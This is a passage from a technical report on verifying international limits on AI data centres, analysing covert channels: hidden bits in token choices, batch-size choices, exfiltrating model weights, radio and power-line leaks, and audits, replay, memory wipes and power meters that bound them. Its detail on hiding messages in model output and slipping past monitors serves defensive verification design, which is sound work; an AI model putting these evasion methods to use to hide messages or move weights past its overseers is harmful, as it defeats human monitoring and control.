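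The 200-fold slowdown is relative to a server that uses all 17 bits of every token. Such a server would produce gibberish, which a much simpler filter could catch. The slowdown is smaller for a sender who keeps the text readable.

The test also used ordinary prompts. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might find prompts that lead to more near-ties, and a prover that poses as its own customer can write as many of these as it likes. Some services also speed up their models by having a smaller model draft the text. In some versions, the large model accepts any draft token that is likely enough, which could give a dishonest server more tokens to choose from.

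Rinberg and colleagues prove tighter bounds on the leak when the receiver doesn't know the seed. For example, if 2% of tokens are a free choice between two options, the leak is only about 0.02 bits per token. A verifier shouldn't rely on these bounds, because the receiver probably works for the prover, which can share the seeds.

DiFR also helps confirm which model produced an answer. According to Rinberg and colleagues, it can detect within 300 tokens whether a provider has secretly compressed the weights to 4 bits each. A variant that compares short summaries of the model's internal numbers needs as few as two tokens.

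### Forty megabits per second

Cankaya and colleagues round the remaining leak to 0.1 bits per token. For a large cluster at full load, this gives

200,000 chips × 2,000 tokens per second × 0.1 bits = 40 million bits per second.

The leak could carry a one-terabyte model out of the building in under three days. Its rate is 8,000 times a limit of 5 kbit/s for the building and 40,000 times a limit of 1 kbit/s. Checking more answers would not help, because the hidden messages stay within what the check accepts.

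The next table shows how little each token may leak if the whole allowance goes to the wording of answers.

| Limit | Allowed leak per token | Reduction needed from 0.1 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 5 kbit/s per 576-chip unit | 0.0043 bits | 23 times |
| 1 kbit/s per 576-chip unit | 0.00087 bits | 115 times |
| 5 kbit/s for the building | 0.0000125 bits | 8,000 times |
| 1 kbit/s for the building | 0.0000025 bits | 40,000 times |

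Cankaya and colleagues call 40 Mbit/s a worst case because they assume that every chip is busy with inference and that the prover controls every answer. But the rate could be higher, since their figure for the leak per token comes from ordinary prompts, and newer chips may produce more than 2,000 tokens per second.

The parties could reduce the leak by taking the final choice of token away from the server. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the server could send its 50 or so most likely tokens to the warden. The warden would add just enough noise to drown out the rounding errors, then pick one. The round trip would take microseconds, compared with about 30 milliseconds to compute a token, but the warden would become part of the service's most time-critical loop. Rinberg and colleagues suggest a simpler approach, in which the server breaks near-ties by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order.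 Some cases would still be on the borderline of what counts as a near-tie.

### Replaying an answer exactly

A more thorough solution is to reproduce the rounding errors as well. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that most of this apparent randomness isn't random. Under the same conditions, a chip normally adds its numbers in the same order and makes the same errors. The exception is an "atomic" addition, in which many parallel threads add to one total in whatever order they finish.

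Most of the conditions the prover must declare for a replay, such as chip type and software, seldom change while a service is running. But the batch size (the number of requests the chips process together) can change at every step, so the prover has to log one extra whole number each time.

Cankaya tested this on rented Nvidia chips with unmodified versions of vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, another widely used program. Most prompts had about 10,000 tokens. Nearly all the models tested, including some from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families, gave bit-for-bit identical results when the conditions stayed the same. Separate A100 cards from two cloud providers gave identical results, and the H100 and H200 matched each other exactly, but results differed between chip generations.

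The exceptions involved models whose weights were stored as low-precision integers. For example, results varied for Kimi-K2-Thinking, and for Qwen3 8B with one routine for unpacking its weights. Cankaya traced the problem to atomic additions in such routines, and Qwen3 8B's results became exactly reproducible with a different routine.

The verifier may not need the same chips as the prover. Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors (CPUs) and imitates each of the GPU's rounding steps. For an input of 4,000 tokens, it exactly reproduced all 71 million intermediate values that an A100 computed in the attention part of one layer of Qwen3-4B. It also reproduced the complete model on an A100, but only for short inputs. It failed on an H100 with an input of 100 tokens, where Nvidia's software switched to a proprietary routine and 38% of the values in one step differed.

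The imitation so far covers only Nvidia chips and "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Most frontier models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Cankaya inspected the code of one such model and found no new kind of arithmetic. Replays of several such models on real chips were exact.

#### What exact replay costs

The prover's main burden is keeping records, because its software can run at normal speed. The alternative is batch-invariant software, which gives the same result whatever the batch size. An early version from Thinking Machines Lab reduced throughput by about 20%, but DeepSeek reports very little overhead for the version it uses in its V4 models.

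Cankaya estimates that replaying 3,200 records a day would keep about three large server CPUs busy, if each record has 6,000 tokens and the model uses 100 billion parameters per token. Imitating the rounding multiplies this by at least ten, so the verifier would need 30 or more CPUs. In a pessimistic case, with 32,000 records a day of 100,000 tokens each, the verifier would need 275 CPUs before imitating the rounding. That figure appears to assume that the CPUs run at their theoretical peak. At the 60% utilisation used in the lower estimate, the verifier would need about 460 CPUs, or at least 4,600 when imitating the rounding. This is still a small number compared with a cluster of 200,000 AI chips.

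#### The choice of batch size

Exact replay still leaves the prover one choice that affects the text, which is how many requests to process together. A different batch size can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. A dishonest prover could try several sizes and use the one that gives the wording it wants, and the output would still pass the replay check.

A choice among 64 batch sizes carries at most 6 bits per step, so at 33 steps per second each running copy of the model can leak at most about 200 bit/s. The real rate should be far lower, since most changes in batch size would not change any tokens. But the upper bound for a unit running 72 copies is 14 kbit/s, so a verifier with a limit of 5 kbit/s could not simply ignore the leak.

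Batch-invariant software would close this channel. But Cankaya points out that the verifier could then no longer tell from the answers how many requests the chips were really handling, which it might want to know when looking for hidden work.

### Can anyone freeze the software?

A reader of Cankaya's system overview objected that exact replay demands far more than the draft implied. Every part of the system has to behave identically, including the mathematical libraries, the communication between chips and the automatic tuning of the code. Much of this software belongs to vendors who don't publish it, and any update can break the match. The prover would have to freeze everything or keep revalidating it. The reader expected this to slow honest work so much that developers would move to unmonitored machines.

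Cankaya replied that the common inference programs already normally produce identical results under fixed conditions. Developers also have a reason of their own to want identical results, since they make training more stable. The reader conceded the point for inference.

The experiments mostly support Cankaya here. Moving from version 12.8 to 12.9 of Nvidia's CUDA software changed nothing on an A100, but a bigger jump from 11.8 to 12.1 changed the model's internal values by 1–5%. The verifier therefore doesn't have to forbid updates, but it needs a copy of every version the prover has used. If it imitates the chips instead of using real ones, someone also has to extend the imitation whenever a vendor adds a new routine. The mismatch on the H100 shows that this can be difficult when the code is secret.

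The objection is stronger for training. The calculations that adjust a model's weights use atomic additions more often, and Cankaya's experiments did not cover them. DeepSeek already uses exact alternatives, but the reader argued that each step of training depends on the ones before it, so the verifier can't check a sample as easily. Cankaya suggests starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until methods for checking training are ready.

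An operating system's network software may also divide the same answer into packets differently each time, so the prover must either store the traffic as it was sent or use special software that divides it the same way every time. Cankaya says a forthcoming publication demonstrates such software.

### Counting unexplained information

Some traffic will probably be impossible to reproduce exactly. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a proposal presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes how to count it towards the limit. When the verifier challenges a randomly chosen output, the prover must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. The better the prediction, the less room is left for results from undeclared work. The prover or the verifier could run this computation in an enclosure that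 the other side controls, or the prover could use a cryptographic proof that reveals nothing else about the data.

Information theory provides a natural unit for such a limit. If the permitted computation gave the observed token a probability p, the token contains

log₂(1/p) bits of unexplained information.

A token predicted with 99.9% confidence adds 0.0014 bits, one at 50% adds 1 bit, and one at 0.1% adds about 10 bits. The average over all the traffic is an upper bound on what the prover can hide in it, whatever encoding the prover uses. The verifier can add this to its estimates for radio, power cables and the other physical channels, and compare the total with a single limit.

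Counting this way also shows how quickly honest traffic could use up the limit. In the test of Llama-3.1-8B on Rinberg and colleagues' own machines, about 0.2% of the points had more than one continuation. If a production service did as well, and each of these points was an even choice between two tokens, the average would be 0.002 bits per token. A unit of 576 chips would then send out about 2.3 kbit/s of unexplained information, almost half of a 5 kbit/s limit, and the whole building would send out 800 kbit/s. Exact replay would remove most of this unexplained information.

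Data other than the answers can leak just as much. If each of the 576 chips reported its temperature once a second, with 8 unpredictable bits per reading, the unit would send out another 4.6 kbit/s. The wrapper around each answer usually contains an identifying code, and ten freely chosen letters and digits can carry about 60 bits. At 1,900 answers a second, that would be 115 kbit/s, as much as the wording of the answers leaks at 0.1 bits per token.

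Fields like these are easier to fix than the wording, because customers don't need them to be unpredictable. The verifier could have the identifying codes come from the joint coin flips, and could require the prover to round off temperatures or keep them inside the perimeter. Cankaya and colleagues leave this to the agreement's rules, because their gateway does not alter the contents of packets. To write those rules, the parties would need a list of everything an AI data centre normally sends out, but Cankaya and colleagues consider the composition of that traffic an open research question.

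## How detection changes the limit: sampling, deterrence and false alarms

A prover who fears detection may leave a covert channel unused, so a verifier can tolerate some channels whose capacity would otherwise be too high.

### When cheating stops paying

Cryptographers traditionally planned for two kinds of opponent. A "semi-honest" opponent follows the rules but tries to learn more than it should, while a "malicious" one will do anything, and protecting against it takes far more resources. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) introduced a middle case, the covert adversary, such as a company, politician or diplomat who will cheat but could not withstand the embarrassment of being caught.

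Under their definition, the honest parties must detect any attempt to cheat with at least a fixed probability, called the deterrence factor. Moderate deterrence can require little extra work. In one of their protocols, one side prepares several scrambled copies of a computation, the other side opens all but one to check them, and the two then use the unopened copy. With three copies and a second precaution applied three times, the deterrence factor is 50%. Raising both numbers to ten increases it to about 90%. A cheater who accepts the risk of detection may still succeed.

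Cankaya applies the idea to treaties with a simple condition. Cheating doesn't pay if

q × L > G,

where q is the probability of detection, L is what exposure would cost the prover, and G is the expected gain. If a secret project is worth 10 and exposure costs 100, a detection probability above 10% is enough. A project worth 80 requires more than 80%, and no probability of detection can deter one worth 200.

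This version assumes that the prover keeps the gain even after being caught. Aumann and Lindell compare this to letting a bank robber keep the money, and they also define a stronger version in which a detected cheater gains nothing. The condition then becomes q × L > (1 − q) × G. Deterring a project worth 80 then requires a detection probability of only 44%, and deterring one worth 200 requires 67%. Audits of old records are closer to the weaker version, because the hidden output has already left the data centre.

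Repeated attempts make detection more likely. A prover who runs a 1% risk of detection every day has a 97% chance of being caught within a year. Layering defences also helps, since three independent layers that each catch 30% of attempts together catch 66%. But Cankaya warns that a prover can rehearse in secret on a replica of the whole system and use only the attacks that work reliably. The verifier should therefore base q on the best attack the prover could have found, which may be far harder to detect than a typical one.

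### What a clean audit rules out

Suppose that a share p of the records is bad. A record that the verifier picks at random is good with probability 1 − p, and n independent picks are all good with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one bad record is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1% of the records are bad, 100 checks will find one 63% of the time, and 300 checks will find one 95% of the time.

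The same formula shows what the verifier can conclude when every check comes back clean. A share p is hard to believe if it would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The borderline is

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If 3,000 checks find no bad records, then the share of bad records is at most about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. The total number of records doesn't matter as long as it is much larger than the sample.

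Cankaya gives the example of a cluster of 200,000 chips that handles 17 billion requests a day. At 2,048 tokens per request, that is about 400 million tokens a second. If every token carried 17 hidden bits, the cluster would leak 6.8 billion bits per second, so a bad share of 0.1% would leak 6.8 million bits per second. The last column below assumes 11,000 checks a day.

| Clean checks | Bad share excluded (95% confidence) | Covert bandwidth still possible | Time needed |
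|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | above 1% | 68 Mbit/s | 40 minutes |
| 3,000 | above 0.1% | 6.8 Mbit/s | 6.5 hours |
| 11,000 | above 0.028% | 1.9 Mbit/s | 1 day |
| 108,000 | above 0.0028% | 190 kbit/s | 10 days |
| 4.1 million | above 0.00007% | 5 kbit/s | 1 year |
| 20 million | above 0.000015% | 1 kbit/s | 5 years |

Even if a day's audit leaves less than 0.028% of the answers in doubt, about 2 Mbit/s of covert communication could still get through, enough to transfer a 70-billion-parameter model within days.

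Enforcing a limit of 5 kbit/s on each of 347 units again takes about 4 million checks, because the verifier needs about 12,000 in each unit to certify every unit separately. About 12,000 checks across the whole building would exclude a total leak of 1.7 Mbit/s, the sum of the unit limits, but the prover could still exceed the limit in a few units by concentrating the whole leak there.

### A cap on volume

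The prover's risk of being caught depends almost entirely on how many bad answers it sends. Sending them twice as fast for half as long carries the same risk. With 11,000 checks a day, the verifier examines one request in 1.6 million, so on average the prover sends 1.6 million bad answers before the verifier finds one. At 17 bits a token, that is about 7 gigabytes. A prover that accepts only a 1% risk of being caught can send about 70 megabytes in total.

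The next table gives the chance of detection for four amounts of hidden data. The last column is for a sender that hides only one bit per token to keep its answers readable.

| Hidden data | Chance of detection at 17 bits per token | Chance of detection at 1 bit per token |
|---|---|---|
| A 20-bit result | 0.00006% | 0.00006% |
| One day's output at 5 kbit/s | 0.8% | 12% |
| One compressed training update (2 GB) | 25% | 99% |
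| A 70-billion-parameter model (70 GB) | over 99.99% | practically 100% |

Sampling is therefore a strong deterrent against moving models and a good one against repeated training updates, but it hardly deters someone who needs only a single short answer from a hidden computation. Even if the verifier checked a hundred times as many records, the chance of catching a 20-bit message would be one in 16,000.

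### What the arithmetic takes for granted

All these figures assume that a check always detects a bad record. If it detects only one in ten, the verifier needs ten times as many checks for the same assurance. If the hidden message stays within the check's tolerance, more checks will not help. Unless the replay is exact, this applies to the 40 Mbit/s that could leak through small choices of wording.

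The prover must also commit to its records before it learns which ones the verifier will pick. Sampling these records can't detect messages sent by radio, sound or any other channel that leaves no record. If the verifier picks requests at random, a prover can put its messages into the longest answers, which carry more data for the same risk of being picked. The verifier could remove this advantage by picking tokens at random and checking the answers that contain them.

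The verifier must also pick records independently of one another. In estimating the resources needed for exact replay, Cankaya has the verifier check 50 batches of 64 requests each, counts these as 3,200 checks, and calculates a 96% chance of detecting a prover that misreports 0.1% of its records. That holds if the false records are scattered at random. A prover that decides which requests run together could group the false records into the same batches. The audit would then amount to only 50 independent checks, and the chance of detection would fall to about 5%.

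### The price of a check

Only 30 to 40 server CPUs should be enough to replay 11,000 requests a day, including the work of imitating the AI chips' rounding. This is based on Cankaya's estimate for 3,200 longer records, which together contain slightly less text. Four million checks in a single day would take around 12,000 CPUs.

AI chips could do the same work with less hardware. Four million requests are about one in 4,200 of the day's total, so 48 of the 200,000 chips could process them at normal efficiency. But exact replay has to reproduce the original batch sizes. Cankaya found that the content of the other requests in a batch didn't affect the result, so the auditing environment could replay several challenged records together or fill the gaps with dummy text. If each batch of about 60 contained only one challenged record and the rest were dummies, the environment would need nearly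 3,000 chips, or 1.5% of the cluster.

The alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the verifier that a stated computation produced a stated output without revealing the private data used. The verifier's devices therefore never have to handle the prover's text or weights. Checking such a proof takes seconds at most, but producing it is slow. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a system called zkLLM takes 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that rate, one chip can produce about 108 proofs a day, so the 11,000 would need about 100 chips, or 0.05% of Cankaya's example cluster. Four million proofs a day would need about 38,000 chips, almost a fifth of the cluster.

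Newer systems are faster. Xia and colleagues list a system from the company Attestable that proves 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on a single H100. At that speed, five chips could prove the daily 11,000, and about 1,800 could prove four million. At the slower end, DeepProve proves 86 to 174 tokens per minute on ordinary processors, for models with fewer than 300 million parameters. Training takes longer to prove. For models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, roughly a thousand times as long as the step itself.

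The audit can remain practical as models grow. Cankaya estimates, by extrapolating from zkLLM, that a model 100 times as large needs ten times as much computation per proof. But the same cluster would answer only a hundredth as many requests, leaving less traffic to hide data in. With 1,000 chips producing 11,000 proofs a day, the covert bandwidth still possible after a day with no detections falls from 1.9 Mbit/s to about 19 kbit/s.

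The proofs' main weakness for this purpose is precision. They work with whole numbers, whereas AI chips round as they go, so the two can produce different words when the top choices are nearly tied. The proof must therefore tolerate some mismatches, which a sender can use to hide a message. Imitating the chips' rounding inside a proof would solve this, but Cankaya lists it as an open problem. Many systems also require the prover to publish the model's architecture. Exact replay is currently the better check for limiting covert bandwidth, although it needs a very secure auditing environment.

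### How much can hide in the noise

Sampling works on recorded traffic. For radio and other physical channels, the verifier has to detect a faint signal in background noise. In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) worked out how much a sender can transmit without being detected.

In their model, a sender transmits to a receiver while a warden listens, and both listeners hear random noise of constant strength. The warden can make two mistakes. It can raise a false alarm when nobody is sending, with probability α, or miss a real transmission, with probability β. Guessing blindly gives α + β = 1. The sender wants the warden to do hardly better than that:

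α + β ≥ 1 − ε, for some small ε.

The result is a square-root law. In N uses of the channel, the sender can reliably transmit a number of bits proportional to √N. If it tries to send more, then as N grows, either the warden will almost certainly detect it or the receiver will be unable to read the message.

The warden's measurements improve with time because it averages the power of N readings, and the random error in that average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. In a 10 kHz band, which gives 20,000 readings a second, the error is about 1% of the noise after one second and 0.003% after a day. The sender has to keep its power within this shrinking margin. The number of bits a faint signal carries per reading is proportional to its power, so N readings carry about N × 1/√N = √N bits, and sending twice as many bits takes four times as long.

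The construction in the proof lets a sender transmit about ε × √N bits if both listeners hear equally well. With ε at 0.1, a sender could get 4,200 bits through a 10 kHz power cable in a day, or 81,000 in a year. In a 1 GHz radio band, it could send 1.3 million bits in a day, an average of 16 bits per second, and about 3 megabytes in a year. A better code might carry two or three times as much. The long-run rate is zero, but Bash and colleagues stress that a significant amount of information can still get through.

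Under the law, a verifier also benefits from pooling its measurements. If one sensor system analyses all 64 power cables of a unit together, a sender that uses all of them can covertly send only eight times as much data as it could through a single cable, because √64 = 8.

The law does not depend on one kind of noise, since *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) proved the same scaling for a broad class of channels with separate symbols. But two exceptions matter here. According to *Hiding Information in Noise* (2015), a sender can maintain a steady covert rate if the warden allows it to transmit ordinary messages. A data centre's permitted links meet this condition. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) adds that a steady rate is possible through the timing of items in a queue if the two ends share a long enough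 secret key. The prover can easily set up such a key in advance, so the verifier still needs a gateway to re-time the packets.

### When a jammer shelters the sender

The law also fails if the warden doesn't know how much noise to expect because its strength keeps changing. If the strength is unknown but constant, the warden can measure it while nobody is sending. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (Sobers, Bash and colleagues, 2016) adds a jammer that picks a new power level at random for each time slot, without knowing whether anyone is sending. The warden then cannot tell a faint signal from a slightly stronger burst of jamming, even with the best possible detector. The sender no longer has to reduce its power as the message gets longer, so the number of hidden bits grows in proportion to N instead of √N. Radio echoes that change over time can have the same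 effect.

A verifier's own jammer lowers the rate at which a receiver can read any signal, but it may also help the prover by making a hidden signal harder to detect. The exception, according to Sobers and colleagues, is when the warden can reconstruct the jamming signal exactly, because it can then subtract that signal and listen to what is left. The version of MIRI's look-through jamming that subtracts known noise does this.

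Even then, the residue after subtraction has to be predictable. Suppose that subtraction removes 39 dB of the jamming in a 1 GHz band and leaves a residue of exactly known strength, while the prover's receiver hears the jammer in full. The square-root law, with ε at 0.1, would then limit the sender to about 170 bits a day. Now suppose that the strength of the residue changes each day within a range of 10% but stays constant during the day. A signal that adds 1% to the residue shifts the day's reading by only a tenth of that range, and listening for longer that day won't help. It could carry about 1,800 bits per second, almost a million times as much. If the sender did this every day, the average of the daily readings would eventually turn out too high, but only a verifier who knew what the average should be without the signal would notice.

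*On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (2016) confirms that a sender can keep up a steady covert rate at a low risk of detection, and that this rate falls towards zero as the sender accepts less risk. A strong deterrent therefore reduces covert bandwidth on these channels even if the sensors stay the same.

The jammer's noise must also be unpredictable to the prover. *Covert Communication with Channel-State Information at the Transmitter* (2017) shows that a sender who knows the noise in advance can communicate covertly at a steady rate. The sender might not need to steal the jammer's secret key to do this. A hidden transmitter close to the jammer may pick up the noise before it reaches a more distant sensor, and adapt its signal in time.

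Jammers should therefore run at a constant average power, or at levels the verifier records and can subtract. Unpredictable pauses are useful because they let the sensors measure the background, but random changes in jamming strength help hide the sender's signal. It may be worth spending more on calibrating the sensors than on more powerful jammers.

### When the alarm is false

Deterrence depends on the prover expecting consequences for cheating, but a failed check isn't proof of cheating. Cankaya points out that a mismatch could also come from a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory, or from auditing software that misjudged an unusual case. The prover has less to fear if it can always blame a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes as a warning against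 escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

This objection is serious because the system makes so many measurements. A building with 347 units has about 22,000 power cables. If the sensor on each cable raised one false alarm every ten years, the building would have six a day. The statistical check that Rinberg and colleagues tested wrongly flags a token in about one in 17 honest answers, so a daily audit of 11,000 answers would produce about 640 false alarms. Nobody has built a complete verification system, so nobody has measured the false-alarm rate of one.

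Excuses make the deterrence condition harder to meet. If the verifier detects half of all violations but can prove only a fifth of those to other governments, each violation has only a 10% chance of being both detected and proven. Excuses can also carry messages, as in the faked failures that Cankaya and colleagues describe.

The parties could agree on an error budget, a rate of failures below which nobody makes accusations, but a prover with reliable machines could use up the budget with deliberate failures. In the example cluster, a budget of one failed check in 1,000 would permit 6.8 Mbit/s of covert traffic, however many records the verifier checked. To keep the building's covert traffic below 5 kbit/s, the budget would have to be less than one in a million.

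Subtracting the normal error rate is not much easier. If 0.01% of honest records fail, a 5 kbit/s leak raises the failure rate by less than a hundredth of that. To distinguish a leak from honest faults with a 5% chance of error in each direction, the verifier would need about 2 billion checks instead of 4 million. It would also have to know the honest failure rate to well within 1% of its value. Honest faults therefore hide a cheater in the same way as noise of uncertain strength. An error budget may be enough to deter model theft, but it cannot support a limit of a few kilobits per second unless honest faults are extremely rare.

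Exact replay reduces the number of faults the verifier has to allow for. Rounding can no longer explain a mismatch, so each check becomes pass or fail. Cankaya argues that this removes the prover's plausible deniability about the numbers in a model's output. Exact replay doesn't cover broken hardware or a batch size that the prover logged wrongly, but it removes what is probably the largest source of false alarms without giving the prover an allowance to exploit.

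The faults that remain require an investigation. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system before deployment, to learn what usually goes wrong, and to agree on steps of increasing disclosure that always end in a finding of either error or malice. The early steps could take little work. The auditing environment might repeat the replay on different hardware, then check a few thousand more records from the same machines and hours. A random bit flip would be unlikely to recur in those records, whereas a prover sending a large file would probably have left many more bad ones. A single short message would leave no such pattern, so investigators may never learn whether an isolated mismatch was deliberate.

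Whoever detects cheating must also be able to convince others that it happened. Aumann and Lindell's original model does not allow this, which *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) describes as a known drawback. *Calling Out Cheaters* describes a remedy in which detection also produces a certificate that anyone can check and nobody can forge to frame an innocent party. Public exposure is much worse for the cheater than private detection, so a small chance of being caught may then be enough to deter cheating.

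The signed hashes from the network taps could provide part of such a certificate. If the prover cannot produce the data behind a hash that both sides recorded, a third country can see that the record is missing. The prover may still blame a failed disk, but the agreement could rule out that excuse by requiring backup copies. A failed replay is harder to prove to outsiders, because the evidence includes the prover's confidential data. The third party's own cluster in the auditing environment would have run the same check, so it could confirm the result without publishing the data.

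## Limiting the hidden computation itself

Bandwidth limits and random checks do little against a 20-bit result, but the verifier can limit the hidden computation that produces it. It can cap the traffic between machines, wipe their memory, meter their electricity use, or require the prover to divide all its work into small tasks. If one of these controls works well enough, the verifier can allow a looser limit on covert bandwidth, at least for some violations.

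### Capping all traffic between machines

An interconnect limit caps the amount of data that groups of chips may exchange, whatever the data contain. In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a prototype from two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, joined by an ordinary 100 Gbit/s Ethernet link. A small program on each server counted the bytes and reported the totals every 15 seconds.

Ordinary training of two small language models sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second across the link, whereas answering text requests averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation had the heaviest inference traffic, peaking at 700 kilobytes per second with only one request every two seconds. Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed a cap of 1 megabyte per second (8 Mbit/s).

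They then tried to evade their own alarm by training an 8-billion-parameter model with DiLoCo and exchanging updates only every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The run still set off the alarm, because each exchange caused a spike of 150 to 200 megabytes per second. A hard cap would have slowed this run without stopping it. The ordinary run's 10 terabytes would take about 83 minutes to send at 2 gigabytes per second and nearly four months at the cap, but the low-communication run's 100 gigabytes would take only 28 hours at the cap.

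A more careful violator could probably have avoided the alarm by compressing its updates and sending them slowly, though Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test compressed updates. With the compression used for Covenant-72B, one update for an 8-billion-parameter model would be about 220 megabytes. Sent over an hour, it would average 61 kilobytes per second, far below the cap and also below a second alarm that they set at 2 gigabytes per hour. Updates for larger models would be harder to hide. With the same compression, an update for a trillion-parameter model would be about 27 gigabytes and would take 7.6 hours to send at the cap.

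The prototype is also far smaller than a real data centre, with models that fit on one or two chips. Its monitoring program ran on the prover's own servers, where Sarbakysh and Moskvin say the readings would be trivial to falsify. The cap might need to change, since they estimate that a 72-chip node serving DeepSeek-R1 could need about 1.4 megabytes per second. They left reinforcement learning for future work, and *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that communication limits might hardly slow it.

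Loading a model quickly would also exceed the cap. At 1 megabyte per second, a one-terabyte model would take 11.6 days to load. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts above the cap, or sending the weights through a server that the verifier trusts, which would confirm that the model is approved before passing it on.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a related design that groups chips into small pods and caps each pod's traffic. The design adds a router that assigns requests to pods at random, which makes it harder for a violator to split one training run across chosen pods. Like the prototype, the design does not examine the contents of the traffic.

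If nobody examines the contents of permitted traffic, the verifier gains little from a strict limit on physical channels. The prover can fill all 8 Mbit/s of that traffic with training updates, 1,600 times what a 5 kbit/s limit on covert communication would allow. Limiting leaks from the building to a few hundred kilobits per second would be enough, because they would add only a few per cent to the permitted traffic.

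Even if the verifier replays the traffic, the cap is a useful second defence because it limits how much information the order of the packets can carry. At 8 Mbit/s, only 50 packets of 200 bytes fit into each 10-millisecond window. Their order can carry about 214 bits (log₂ 50!) per window, or 21 kbit/s, compared with over 1 Gbit/s on a full 100 Gbit/s link.

### Wiping the machines' memory

An interconnect limit does not affect training that stays inside one perimeter, where a 576-chip unit could train a model like Covenant-72B in about 18 days. If the verifier could wipe the unit's memory every day, the wipes would erase the work before training finished.

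The verifier can place little trust in the prover's claim that it has erased everything, so the verifier needs proof. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes filling the memory with random data and then testing whether the data are still there. Random data cannot be compressed, so a machine that can return any part of them on request has no room for anything else. The prover must fill all its devices at the same time, or it could move a hidden file from one disk to another before the wipe.

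A rack can have about 500 terabytes of memory and storage in total, so sending enough random data to fill it would take two to three hours over a 400 Gbit/s link. Amodo Design therefore has the machine generate the data itself from a short seed.

This creates an opportunity to cheat, because the prover could keep only the seed and calculate each answer when the verifier asks for it. To prevent this, each value is a hash of earlier values, and the verifier sets a deadline. The processors that Amodo Design tested can calculate 40.9 million hashes per second, so in one millisecond they can calculate

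40,900,000 × 0.001 = 40,900 hashes.

With this construction, recalculating any value the verifier might ask for takes at least 65,536 hashes, so a machine that answers within a millisecond must have had the value in memory.

#### Results of the first test

This method requires a lot of computation to be secure, because the machine also has to calculate many intermediate values that it doesn't keep. Filling 130 gibibytes (about 140 gigabytes) as a single structure would require over 2,000 hashes for each stored value and take about 61 hours. Dividing the memory into smaller structures and filling them in parallel is much faster. Based on tests on H200 chips, Amodo Design estimates that wiping the working memory of one GB200 tray, a drawer of chips in a newer rack, would take 43 minutes. These figures correct its first published results, which left out part of the security requirement.

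Disks take far longer to wipe. The test drive was advertised as writing at 4,000 megabytes per second, but it slowed after about 12 gibibytes and averaged only 160 mebibytes per second over the full terabyte. At that speed, wiping a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage would take over 24 hours. Even a weekly wipe would take up 14% of the machine's working time, whereas a 43-minute wipe would take up 3% if done daily and 0.4% if done weekly.

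Some memory always stays unwiped, because the machine needs an operating system and drivers to carry out the wipe. On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, the program wiped over 1,900 megabytes of the 2 gigabytes of memory and all of the attached drive. For large AI systems, Amodo Design expects to leave less than one gibibyte unwiped in total, but it has not yet built the stripped-down software. It also has no method yet for wiping network switches, which have their own memory.

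Amodo Design plans to try writing to several disks at once and wiping only part of a system each time. The cloud provider Lambda lists 276 terabytes of disk storage for a rack of 72 chips, or 3.84 terabytes per chip. If each chip's share were on a separate drive, writing to all the drives in parallel would take about 6.4 hours at the speed in the test. Amodo Design is also considering a simpler solution, which is to keep the storage outside the machines that need wiping. The rack would then have to reload its model after every wipe, so a strict interconnect cap would need an exception for approved weights.

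#### Borrowing memory from a neighbour

A machine could also cheat by storing the random data somewhere else and fetching it when the verifier asks. Cankaya points out that the verifier must rule this out, either by timing the answers or by disconnecting the machine. Reading from another server's memory takes one or two microseconds over a fast internal link, so a one-millisecond deadline would not catch this cheating. The verifier therefore has to wipe everything on the same internal network at the same time.

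A covert channel of 5 kbit/s out of the perimeter is much too slow for this trick, because each stored value in Amodo Design's test has 256 bits and would take 51 milliseconds to arrive. A channel would need at least 256 kbit/s to deliver one within the deadline. The verifier must block the permitted links during the test, but it does not need an especially strict limit on covert communication.

The more tests the verifier runs, the less memory the prover could hold back undetected. To rule out one withheld gigabyte in a rack with 37 terabytes of memory, the verifier needs about 111,000 clean tests for 95% confidence, by the same 3/n rule as for audits. At one millisecond each, the tests would take less than two minutes. The verifier would also have to calculate the correct answers. Amodo Design expects this to be the slow part, but the verifier can do it in advance.

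### What a power meter can rule out

Every calculation uses electricity, and a verifier can meter the power supply without trusting the prover's chips. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates β, the largest amount of hidden work consistent with the meter reading, as a fraction of what the machine could do in the same period if it ran only the declared type of work. A β of 0.1 means that hidden work could use up to a tenth of the machine's capacity.

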